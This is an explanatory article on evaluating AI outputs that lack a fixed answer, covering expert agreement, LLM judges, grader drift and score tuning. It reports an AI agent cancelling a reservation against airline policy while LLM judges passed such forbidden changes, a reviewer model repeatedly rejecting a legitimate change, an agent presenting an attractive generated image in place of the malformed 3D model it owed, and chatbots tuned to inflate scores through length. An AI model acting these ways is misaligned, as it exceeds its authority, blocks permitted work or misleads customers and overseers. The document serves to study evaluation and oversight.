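# Expert agreement and automated scores as standards for evaluating AI on tasks without a fixed right answer

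## Ground truth, automated scores and expert ratings

Evaluating an AI system involves giving it tasks and scoring its outputs. This is easy for an arithmetic problem, which has one answer that anybody can check an output against. But much of what people now ask of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no single right answer. Examples include comforting a person in distress, drafting a business plan and marking an essay. The evaluator still needs a score for these tasks and has to decide what that score should measure. Usually, either a program scores the outputs automatically or people qualified in the field, such as doctors, teachers or lawyers, judge them.

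Suppose a worried pregnant woman asks a chatbot whether she can keep lifting weights. It replies that light exercise is fine and that she should stop if she feels pain. A program compares the wording of this reply with a reference answer that a midwife wrote beforehand, and scores it 0.31 out of 1. A second language model gives the reply 4 out of 5. Two doctors then read it. One gives it 4, and the other gives it 2 because it doesn't warn her about weights that could fall on her abdomen.

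The evaluator now has four numbers and can't tell from them alone which to believe. That depends on the **anchor**, the judgement or check that the evaluator treats as final when scores conflict. If the anchor is the doctors' joint verdict, the 0.31 and the language model's 4 are estimates of that verdict. If the anchor is the midwife's text, the doctors' objection doesn't affect the score.

The numbers are invented, but the disagreements are real. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reply that a clinician and a language model both marked as incomplete. The clinician faulted it for not warning about weights dropping on the abdomen, while the model faulted it for not mentioning conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Clinician and model reasons matched fully for only 24.6% of the replies that both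 marked as incomplete. Doctors also differ from each other. In *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of language models that explain discharge instructions to simulated patients, one physician consistently rated clarity and clinical relevance about a point lower than a colleague did. The two gave identical ratings 40–55% of the time and came within a point of each other 85–90% of the time, but they shared only 20 cases.

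**Ground truth** is the answer that an evaluator treats as correct when scoring an output. It comes from the anchor, so if the two doctors settle on "incomplete", that verdict becomes the ground truth for the reply. The phrase comes from remote sensing in the 1960s, where it meant a measurement made on the ground rather than an interpretation of data from a distance. It suggests something solid, and Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position* that it misleads, because somebody always chose who would label the data, what to record and when. In one of their examples, a research team trained a program to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy. The team then regrouped the same pixels into 5 broader types, trained again and got 92%. Which set of labels should count as true depends on what the map is for.

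### Why the right answer moves

Even a carefully chosen anchor may not give a stable answer, because the answer can depend on the rater's values, on facts missing from the text, or on the date.

An answer is *subjective* when it depends on the values of the person rating it. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, the physicians chose between holding a psychiatric patient against their will to keep them safe and sending them home to respect their freedom. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. This shows that qualified people with identical information can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. The researchers wrote the cases to force such conflicts between values, so the figure does not measure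 how often doctors disagree in ordinary care.

Asking a language model the same question several times does not reveal this disagreement among physicians. The typical model in the study gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, and it was no less consistent where the physicians disagreed. The wording of a criterion can also hide disagreement. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) points out that "harmful" may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and that each of these has unclear boundaries. A model that has to return a label picks one interpretation, often without telling the user that there were others.

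An answer is *context-dependent* when it depends on facts about the user or the setting that the text omits. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected real conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and had a language model score the safety of the health advice from 1 to 7. For 5,657 conversations, they could also give the scoring model a profile of the user, drawn from what the user had told ChatGPT earlier. One reply recommending heavy compound exercises for muscle tone scored 6 without the profile, but 1 when the profile included the user's past surgery on the small intestine. About a quarter of the conversations rated low-risk without the profile were rated high-risk with it.

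No clinician rescored those conversations, and the second-pass instructions let the model deduct an extra point for vulnerable users, which would explain some of the fall. But the model's separate ratings of the likelihood and severity of harm moved in the same direction, even though the rules for those ratings had not changed. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), which reports an earlier experiment with invented user profiles, also found that scores for identical advice dropped from 5 to 3 when users were highly vulnerable. Together, these results leave little doubt about the direction of the effect, though its exact size is uncertain.

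An answer is *unstable* if it changes over time. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, had experts recheck a 2025 set of cancer questions against current treatment guidelines. For liver cancer, where the guideline changes one to three times a year, 92.2% of the questions still matched. For the most common form of lung cancer, with four to six new versions a year, only 43.8% did. The researchers then retrained a small language model on current guidelines. Its accuracy on up-to-date lung-cancer cases rose from 44.8% to 58.4%, but its score on the old lung-cancer questions fell from 32.7% to 23.2% because the outdated answer key counted current answers as wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) reports the same fault in older tests of factual knowledge, which mark answers that are now true as wrong.

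A single task can show more than one of these. *ModelCitizens* (2025), a study of toxic language online, found that toxicity ratings differ between people inside and outside the group a post targets, and that the surrounding conversation also affects them. The question about lifting weights shows all three. Doctors may disagree about how to weigh the risk of a rare injury against the woman's wish to keep training. The right advice changes if she has pre-eclampsia and did not mention it, and it may change again when a professional body revises its guidance. An evaluator can supply the missing fact and date the answer key, but neither step removes the difference in values.

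### Kinds of automated score

An **automated score** is any score that a program produces without a person judging the output. Its makers still make assumptions, which differ with the kind of score.

The oldest kind of automated score for free text measures *overlap with a reference*, a reply that someone wrote in advance. ROUGE-1, a common version, can measure the share of the reference's words that appear in the output. If the reference is "Do not lift heavy weights while pregnant", the output "Do lift heavy weights while pregnant" contains six of the seven words and scores 0.86, though it gives the opposite advice. "Please avoid barbells until after the birth" gives similar advice but contains none of the words and scores 0. Anyone who relies on such a score assumes that the reference is right and that similar wording means similar content. *An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed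 by Verifiable Clinical Calculators* (2025) used four overlap measures, a keyword check and a language model as checker. It also graded every reply by hand, on the view that none of the six automated methods could fully replace manual grading.

*Executable tests* suit tasks where the system's output has an effect that can be checked. The evaluator runs a program that the system wrote and sees whether it returns the expected results, or lets the system book a flight and then looks in the database for the right reservation. Checking the final state lets the system reach it in its own way. This method assumes that the tests cover what the user wanted and that nothing outside them matters. For example, a booking agent passes if it reserves the correct seat, even if it first gave the customer false information about refunds.

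An **LLM judge** is a large language model (LLM) that grades or compares outputs. It may score one output at a time, choose the better of two or rank a whole list, with or without a reference. The evaluator assumes that the judge understands "good" as intended, but often nobody has defined what is intended. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) looked at three papers that tested LLM judges on the fluency of the same collection of summaries. Only one gave the judges the definition that the original human raters had used. Another used a new definition, and the third gave none.

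An evaluator can limit the judge's discretion with a **rubric**, a written list of criteria. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), the judge compares a chatbot's answer to a patient with the answer a physician gave. Full marks require the same core explanation, next steps, warnings and level of urgency. An answer with exactly one gap, such as a missing warning sign, gets half marks, and an answer that conveys dangerously less urgency gets none. The evaluator assumes that the physician was right and that the rubric lists the faults that matter.

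A rubric grader is only partly automated, because experts choose the criteria before seeing the output and a model then applies them. This complicates any claim that such a grader "agrees with experts". DeLucia and colleagues encountered this problem with HealthBench, a large set of health conversations, each with its own checklist written by clinicians. Their reference verdicts came from a language model that applied those checklists. Other models using the same checklists separated complete from incomplete replies very well, scoring 0.85 to 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With general rubrics instead, they scored 0.50 to 0.66. The researchers rightly set the high figures aside as circular, since the reference verdicts and the verdicts being tested were based on the same checklists.

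### Reliability and validity

**Reliability** is how much repeated or independent ratings of the same thing agree. **Validity** is how well a score measures what it is meant to measure. Random error lowers reliability, while systematic error, which pushes scores in the same direction each time, lowers validity, sometimes without affecting reliability.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write a rating as a sum:

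rating = true value + item difficulty + rater tendency + momentary noise

Difficulty is a property of the item, such as an ambiguous sentence that misleads everybody. Tendency is a property of the rater, such as a physician who marks a point lower throughout. Noise covers tiredness and distraction. This model comes from classical test theory, a branch of psychology that defines reliability as the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the observed ratings. If the true quality of a set of replies has a variance of 3 and unrelated random error adds 1, reliability is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. A constant tendency to mark low adds nothing to the variance of one rater's scores, so that rater can be perfectly reliable and still be a point off every time. The definition also assumes that each item has one true value. For subjective tasks, Chew and colleagues let the true value differ from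 rater to rater, so some of what looked like error is treated as a real difference of view.

Four replies are enough to show that an automated grader can be perfectly repeatable and still wrong. A hypothetical grader passes any reply longer than 150 words, but its owner doesn't know this.

| Reply | Words | Doctors' agreed verdict | Grader, first run | Grader, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
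| B | 240 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| C | 95 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| D | 210 | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The grader's two runs match on all four replies, but the grader doesn't match the doctors on any of them. A grader that passed every reply without reading it would be just as repeatable and would match the doctors on two of the four.

Real LLM judges show a milder form of this, often keeping their verdict when the substance of a claim changes. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven LLM judges scientific claims edited in two ways. Some edits changed only the style, while others changed how far the claim went beyond its evidence, and human annotators confirmed the direction of that change. The judges correctly kept their verdict after 94.5% of the stylistic edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the substance.

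A reliability coefficient alone will not reveal that a judge is too lenient. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, constructed short science answers so that the correct verdict on each line of a ten-point checklist was known beforehand. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was lenient: it accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Yet a standard index of how consistently the checklist lines rank the answers was 0.522 for the judge and 0.523 for error-free verdicts. The leniency was visible only in the comparison with known answers. Nobody can construct such answers for counselling or business plans, so evaluators turn to experts.

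Evaluators generally work in the order that Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) set out for LLM judges in *LLJ Cards*. The evaluator picks the cases, decides whether to score outputs singly or against each other, and writes down the criteria. The evaluator should also choose the anchor at this point, before anyone has seen scores that might lead them to prefer one. Next the evaluator sets up the grader, tries out versions of it on a small sample that includes hard cases, and scores everything with the version that works best. Where experts are the anchor, they rate at least some of the same outputs, and the evaluator measures how well they agree with one another before measuring how well the grader agrees with them. The evaluator then reports the scores with evidence that they measure what they are meant to. That evidence applies only to a particular use, so a judge that did well on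 news summaries needs a fresh check before it grades medical advice, and another later if its scores may have drifted from the experts' judgement.

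## How automated scores drift away from expert judgement

An automated score can replace expert ratings only while the relation between the two stays the same. **Drift** is a change in that relation, either over time or from one system to another. For example, a chatbot's scores may rise over a year while experts rate its replies no higher, or an automated grader may agree with experts on one chatbot but overrate another.

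Drift does the most damage when it affects systems unequally. Suppose experts would give system A 62 points out of 100 and system B 58. A grader that adds 6 points to both reports 68 and 64, so A still leads by 4. A grader that adds 2 points to A and 8 to B reports 64 and 66, and B now leads. In general,

grader's gap = experts' gap + (error on A − error on B)

which here is 4 + (2 − 8) = −2. The order reverses whenever the grader overrates B by over 4 points more than it overrates A. Knowing the average error, 5 points, doesn't help, because subtracting 5 from both scores gives 59 and 61 and leaves B in front. The evaluator needs the error for each system, and only expert ratings of both can supply it.

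### A new grader or new instructions

Automated graders change over time because companies update and retire models, and evaluators switch to cheaper ones. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), four models judged the work of coding agents, but one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped returning verdicts after 7,653 of 8,750 cases. The researchers based their main analysis on the other three.

A project to train open medical language models shows how much scores can change with a new grader. HealthBench, a set of health conversations with clinicians' checklists, originally used GPT-4.1 as its grader. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) used Gemma-4-31B instead. To check the effect, they graded answers from gpt-oss-120b, for which OpenAI had already published scores assigned by GPT-4.1, and then had a third model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, regrade the same answers.

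| Grader | All conversations | Hard conversations | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI's figures) | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

The last column covers 34 general criteria that apply across many conversations, whereas most checklist items behind the other columns apply to only one. Gemma scored the model 6.9 points higher than GPT-4.1 did overall and 11.6 points higher on the hard conversations, but 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria, so no single constant can correct its scores. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues concluded that Gemma is more lenient on the specific items and stricter on the general ones. Switching from GPT-4.1 to Gemma would therefore favour a system that earns most of its points on specific items, which is how B could overtake A.

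OpenAI and the MeditronFO team generated their answers separately, so differences between the answers could explain some of the gap, though probably not much. The team ran gpt-oss-120b at its lowest reasoning setting, yet Gemma gave it higher scores than OpenAI reported for the highest setting, both overall and on the hard conversations. Gemma and Qwen graded identical answers, so this problem doesn't affect the comparison between them, and their scores still differ by 9.4, 15.8 and 5.9 points. These results all concern one model, however, so they don't show two real systems swapping ranks.

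It also doesn't show that Gemma is a poor grader. On the consensus criteria, Gemma agreed with individual physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another. But that check didn't cover the conversation-specific criteria, where Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1. A grader can agree well with experts on one kind of criterion and still raise the overall score by being lenient on another kind that nobody checked.

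New instructions can shift an automated judge's scores even if the judge model stays the same. *Who Drifted* (2026), which develops tests to tell a changed judge from a changed system, simulates an unannounced policy change by rewriting the judge's prompt. The new prompt instructs the judge to penalise every error it notices and to choose the lower score when unsure between two. Someone who saw only the falling scores might conclude that the system had got worse.

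A change in scores on stored, unaltered outputs is a sign that the grader has changed. For example, a five-point overnight gain on last month's replies cannot come from an improvement in the chatbot. Regrading stored outputs doesn't show whether the old or the new grader is closer to the experts. It also misses the problem that *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* was designed to study, in which the judge stays fixed but its error depends on the version of the agent it is judging.

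### Graders that lean in one direction

An automated grader that never changes can still score answers consistently higher or lower than experts do. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, tested language models on 615 questions from business-school cases, such as how to value a luxury carmaker or whether a hospital should promote a brilliant but uncooperative doctor. A small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked each answer against criteria drawn from the instructor's solution. To check its marking, the study had three people with experience of business-school grading write their own criteria and mark the same ten answers before seeing any automated marks. The model's marks were 6.4 points higher than theirs on average.

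The figure is a reason to suspect leniency, but it is too uncertain to use as a correction. It is based on only ten answers, and for one of them the three human marks ranged from 0% to 100%. The human graders also worked from different checklists, so the gap reflects both how generously each marked and what each was looking for.

Equal leniency towards every system would not change the ranking. Patel and colleagues tested the ranking by regrading three leading models' answers with two more small judge models. All three judges put the models in the same order overall, though they agreed on the full order for only 35% of individual questions. Their overall agreement makes it less likely that the ranking depends on one judge's quirks, but it can't reveal a preference that all three share, such as one for fluent writing over accurate writing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI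 evaluation, warns that chains of models judging models can come to agree with one another while moving away from human judgement.

AI models can also mark essays too close to the middle of the scale. In a study led by the University of Cambridge, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 undergraduate essays from three British universities. Their marks matched the degree class awarded by human examiners only about half the time, according to 张 (2026) in *AI与人* ("AI and People"), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. The models tended to take a few points off an essay that the examiners had given 75 and add a few to one they had given 50. Accuracy stayed between 35% and 65% even when the researchers gave the models full marking criteria and the expected spread of marks.

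An average can hide this pull towards the middle. Suppose examiners give two essays 75 and 50, and the grader gives them 71 and 54. Both pairs average 62.5, so the grader seems unbiased, but it has cut the gap between the essays from 25 points to 17. If it compresses other marks in the same proportion, an essay worth 72 gets 69 and misses a first, which usually starts at 70 in Britain. The essays stay in the same order, but the grader gets the decisions that matter most to strong and weak students wrong.

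All three models also gave higher marks to essays with more words, a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences. When the researchers submitted the same essay at different times, the mark barely changed. The direction of bias can't be assumed either, since Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reported marks that were too high overall.

The average difference between a grader's scores and an expert's can hide bias, so an evaluator also has to compare the scores within different groups of work. Separating strong, middling and weak work shows whether the grader pulls scores towards the middle, and separating long and short answers shows whether it scores long answers too generously. Grouping the work by the developer of the system that produced it can show whether the grader gives higher scores to models from its own family, a concern with the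 automated grader for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks.

### Criteria that change during marking

Sometimes automated scores drift away from expert judgement because the experts' criteria change while the grader stays the same. People need criteria to judge outputs, but they often discover what they care about only by reading the outputs. Shankar and colleagues named this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), which introduced EvalGen, a tool that helps people build automated checks by suggesting criteria as they review a model's outputs.

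An evaluator grading replies to a pregnant woman who asks about lifting weights might begin with the criterion "tells her when to stop". After reading thirty replies, a doctor notices that none mentions the risk of a weight falling on her abdomen, and adds that as a requirement. A reply that passed under the original rubric would now fail, but an automated grader still using that rubric will pass it. The grader's agreement with the doctor will drop even though the grader hasn't changed. The doctor's new standard may well be better, so the remedy is to update the rubric and grade the earlier replies again.

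Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, recorded how two people's labels changed after they clarified their instructions. They first judged whether an AI agent had followed company policy in 120 conversations with a simulated customer, and agreed on 65.0% of them. They then met to settle a question the instructions had left open, and decided that an agent complied if the outcome complied, even if it had made and corrected mistakes. When they judged the conversations again, separately, they agreed on 74.2%. Both also marked more conversations as compliant, which by itself makes chance agreement more likely. An automated judge fitted to the first set of labels would have looked too strict when compared with the second set.

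Human raters can also drift without agreeing on a new rule. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of people evaluating chatbot answers over several rounds, found that evaluators merged separate criteria into a few broad impressions and that their judgements shifted between rounds. Length and the number of references also swayed them, even when the references were of doubtful quality. So a growing gap between the experts and the automated grader might mean the experts have refined their standard, or that they have become less careful.

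When experts disagree with the grader, an evaluator can ask them why. If they keep overruling it for a reason that the rubric doesn't mention, the criteria have probably changed. If they can't give a reason, or mark the same reply differently a week later, they may simply have changed their minds. Some tools are now designed for criteria that emerge late. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, which builds scoring rules from examples by identifying what outputs with the same score have in common and how they differ from the rest.

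### Systems tuned to the score

Once people use a score to train or choose a system, they reward whatever raises the score, including things that experts don't value. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. It can happen even when nobody intends to cheat. If a team tries twenty versions of a chatbot that experts would rate equally and picks the one with the highest score, it will tend to pick the one with the most of whatever the automated grader overrates. *EPC* (2026), a protocol for measuring how AI agents adapt to their evaluators, points out that even a well-calibrated evaluator can pass on its preferences to an agent that keeps adjusting to its feedback.

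The MeditronFO models show how a score can rise partly through length. The team retrained six language models on medical questions with answers written by gpt-oss-120b. All six then scored higher on HealthBench, and all six wrote longer answers. The largest, Apertus-70B, went from 39.4 to 49.3 points while its average answer grew from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. The team then applied a length adjustment published by OpenAI, which takes off 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000:

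- before retraining: 39.4 − 1.47 × (3,250 − 2,000)/500 = 35.7
- after retraining: 49.3 − 1.47 × (5,061 − 2,000)/500 = 40.3

The gain of about 10 points shrinks to 4.6. Two of the other models go from a small gain to a loss, EuroLLM-22B from +3.5 points to −3.3 and Gemma-3-27B from +0.8 to −1.4.

The team trained on another model's answers and never on HealthBench scores, so this is weaker evidence than a system trained directly on the grader's verdicts would provide. It does show what such training could exploit. The adjustment for length is also a convention, and an answer may be longer because it includes a warning that a doctor would want. Most of the gain came from completeness, while communication scores fell in four of the six models.

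A second measure helps separate real gains from padding. Three language models acted as judges, comparing answers from before and after retraining with a method the team had tested against clinicians' preferences. By majority vote, the retrained Apertus-70B had a win rate of 89.7%, counting ties as half. The two judges tested for a length effect showed almost no preference for its longer answers, so its improvement is probably real, though smaller than the raw score implies. For EuroLLM-22B, the comparisons by one of the three judges showed no improvement.

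The warning sign of drift is an automated score that rises along with a surface feature, such as length, while a measure not used in tuning stays flat. Fresh expert ratings are the safest such measure because the system has had no chance to adapt to them.

### Vague words with a hidden reading

A judge may apply one meaning of a word such as "harmful" without stating it, so changing judges can reverse a ranking even when the rubric stays the same. Suppose system A sometimes humiliates users and system B sometimes recommends unsafe exercises. A judge that mainly counts physical harm will rate A safer, while one that gives more weight to distress may prefer B.

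Definitions narrow the range of interpretations but still leave room for disagreement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite an OpenAI rubric for detecting political bias, which is quite detailed but still relies on phrases such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "valid justification" that people from different political traditions would apply differently. They also discuss an experiment in which a panel of judge models applied the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. The judges disagreed about what benefits humanity in 85% of scenarios. The experimenters treated this as inconsistency to reduce by tightening the rules. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see it as a sign that the rule allows several defensible readings, and argue that unanimous judges might be worse because they would make one reading look like the only one.

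Disagreement between an automated score and an expert is useful to an evaluator whichever side is right, because it shows where the rubric can be read in more than one way. One proposed check is to give a model several paraphrases of the same policy and send the case to a person if the model's verdicts differ. An expert can then say which reading the evaluation needs, or whether it should report more than one.

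The check works only if the judge responds to the wording, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives reason to doubt that it does. The paper reversed the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations but left the replies unchanged, so a judge that followed the criteria should have reversed its verdict every time. It did so in 16.8% of cases when the replies came from the model Gemma and 32.2% when they came from LLaMA. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria and the researchers checked them by hand only informally, so some may not have been true opposites. Even so, identical verdicts under five paraphrases may mean either that the policy is clear or that it had little effect on the judge's verdict.

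### A repeatable judge and a simple rule

Im's agent study also compared a judge with other ways of scoring the same work. It used tau2-bench, in which an AI agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline or a shop and can change records in a database. Im ran 90 tasks with two agent models, four set-ups and three repetitions, producing 2,160 conversations. The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with what the task required. Companies that run such agents usually have no such answer key, so they ask a language model to read the transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded.

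The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, evaluated each transcript twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it matched the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2% of cases. In nearly all the mismatches, the judge was more lenient than the benchmark. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 of the 1,153 that the benchmark passed. Passing every conversation would have matched the benchmark in 53.4% of cases, less than three percentage points below the judge's rate.

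Benchmarks can be wrong too, so Im needed human verdicts to see whether the judge or the benchmark had erred. Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any automated verdicts or the answer key. When the results were weighted to represent the full set, the judge matched their verdict on whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 58.4% of cases, and the benchmark matched it in 81.8%. Two annotators from one company provide limited evidence, but the benchmark still matched much more often when the comparison was restricted to labels on which they had agreed independently.

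In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent had made a forbidden change to the database. In one, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy didn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed all 11 conversations, even when its prompt included the policy. Some transcripts had exceeded the judge's input limit, but removing the limit changed only one of these verdicts.

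Im also tried a rule that uses no language model. The rule fails the agent if the task called for a change to the database and the agent made none, or if the agent made a change when the task called for none. The table compares this rule with judges that read the full transcripts.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions about changing data caught (of 53) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
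|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

The stronger judge still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. When given the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right. It had become stricter without becoming better at telling good work from bad. The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes and failed only 2 of the 55 correct conversations.

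The rule's perfect record is partly due to how forbidden changes were defined. Im counted a change as forbidden if the annotators judged the decision wrong and the task hadn't called for a change. The rule flags every change the task hadn't called for, so it could hardly miss a forbidden one. It also requires someone to specify beforehand which requests should lead to a change, and it doesn't check whether an expected change was the right one. If a customer wants a flight and the agent books the wrong one, the rule passes it. That is why it caught only 24 of the 53 wrong decisions, fewer than the stronger judge. The 11 cases do show that a judge reading a courteous conversation can easily overlook an unauthorised action.

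Automated checks can also fail because they don't receive the evidence they need. Im tested a language model that reviewed each database change before the agent made it, and found that it did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In one conversation, this reviewer rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly on the grounds that nothing confirmed the order was still pending. The shop's database had returned the order's status, but the status started at character 950 of the message, and the reviewer received only the first 800 characters.

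The study supports two practical conclusions. Evaluators who report only a judge's repeatability leave out the figure that matters, its agreement with people. And when part of a task depends on a fact that a program can look up, the program may grade that part better. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) supports the second conclusion with an even simpler fact, whether an answer contained any word from a banned list. An OpenAI judge sometimes reported banned words that weren't in the answer, or objected to words that weren't on the list but had a related meaning. People audited 18 of its disputed verdicts and found one of these errors in 16. A text search would have avoided both errors, though it couldn't have assessed the quality of the physics.

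## Deciding whether experts should set the standard

In Im's study, a simple program could catch every forbidden booking change because a database records what an agent did, but no database records whether a reply to a distressed person was wise. An evaluator who scores both kinds of work needs a standard for each, and there are four main candidates. An *executable check* is a program that tests the output. A *real-world outcome* is what later happens to people who use the output, such as an injury or a bankruptcy. *Users' preferences* are the ratings or choices of the people the output is for. *Expert agreement* is the shared judgment of qualified people about the output.

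### Four questions to ask in order

For each requirement, the evaluator can ask these questions and stop at the first yes:

1. Can a program check it?
2. Will a real-world outcome arrive in time?
3. Can users see the faults that matter?
4. Do qualified people share a standard?

Checks and outcomes come first because they can settle a dispute between people. Users come before experts because the output is for them, and experts are needed only for what users can't judge.

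Mathematics is the clearest case where a program can check the requirement. If someone writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a small program confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so a vote among mathematicians would add nothing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem. A proof in ordinary prose also still needs a grader, a problem that the benchmark QEDBench addresses.

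Outcomes are often too slow or too rare to serve as the standard. Suppose one user in 1,000 suffers a serious injury after following one chatbot's advice, and two in 1,000 after following another's. A trial would need about 23,500 users of each chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. By the time it finished, both companies might have replaced their models.

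Users can judge whether an explanation was clear or a tone was kind, but there are some faults they can't see. The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, includes a commission to redesign a bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the room, but Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that an image generator made the picture. The 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture would probably have been pleased.

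If the first three answers are no, the evaluator has to find out whether qualified people share a standard. The physicians who disagreed about whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily did not share one, and asking more physicians would have measured the disagreement without resolving it.

One task can need several anchors. The reply to the pregnant woman who asks about lifting weights has at least four requirements:

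| Requirement | Anchor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The emergency phone number is correct | Executable check | A program can compare it with an official list |
| The advice is easy to follow | Users | The woman knows whether she understood it |
| The reply warns about the risks that apply to her | Expert agreement | She can't notice that a warning is missing |
| Women who follow the advice are not injured more often | Real-world outcome | Only a follow-up study can show this |

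The last answer will arrive too late to help choose between two chatbots this month, so the evaluator has to rely on experts' judgment instead. The evaluator also has to decide whether failing one requirement should override success on the others. If a program adds the four results together, a high score for friendly tone can offset a wrong emergency number.

### The argument for experts

The case for making experts the anchor has three premises:

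- Experts notice faults that other people and programs miss.
- Experts know the standards of practice in their field, meaning what a working professional would accept.
- When experts agree without consulting one another, their agreement is evidence that they share a standard.

If all three premises are true, expert agreement is the best available standard wherever checks, outcomes and users can't provide one. Experts could still be wrong, and each premise can be false in a particular field.

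### Whether experts notice more

Emotional support is a good test of the first premise because a harmful reply can feel kind. For example, a user might write that a friend left her out of a dinner on purpose. A reply can soothe her ("that sounds painful"), reframe the event ("she may have thought you were away") or agree with her interpretation ("she clearly wanted to hurt you"). Agreement may be pleasant to read but strengthen a mistaken belief.

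In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) compared how well different raters detect these behaviours. They took 30 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice, and had GPT-5.6 answer each one once with no assigned role, once as a friend and once as a therapist. Ninety-four American adults without clinical training rated the 90 replies, with about three people rating each reply. Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme independently rated 60 of the replies.

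The two trained raters both marked a form of endorsement as present in 30 instances. A majority of the lay raters caught 18 of these (60%, 95% confidence interval 42–75%). They missed the rest even though they had been asked to look for endorsement, using a simplified version of the same rubric. The lay majority agreed with the trained raters more often, 86% of the time, on instances that both trained raters had marked as free of endorsement.

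Lay ratings of helpfulness didn't show the difference either. On a scale from 0 to 4, the friend's replies averaged 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78. But in a larger set of almost 9,000 replies, two LLM judges found more endorsement and less reframing in the friend's replies than in the therapist's.

The table shows how closely the different raters agreed, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

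| Raters compared | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert with the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max with the experts' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with the experts' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Lay average with the experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The experts agreed least on endorsement, the behaviour that lay raters most often missed. With so few replies, their 0.40 is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Averaging two people's ratings cancels some of each person's quirks and makes the result easier to match, so the LLM judges' higher figures don't show that they are better than the experts. The same effect helps the lay average, so its 0.41 doesn't show that lay raters are as good as experts.

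The study supports the premise only for clear cases, because it counted endorsement only when both experts had seen it. It also doesn't show that the endorsement that lay raters missed did any harm. Chi and colleagues didn't follow up any users, and they point out that endorsement can be appropriate when somebody really has been treated unfairly. The behaviour that the experts noticed and lay raters overlooked may not have been a fault.

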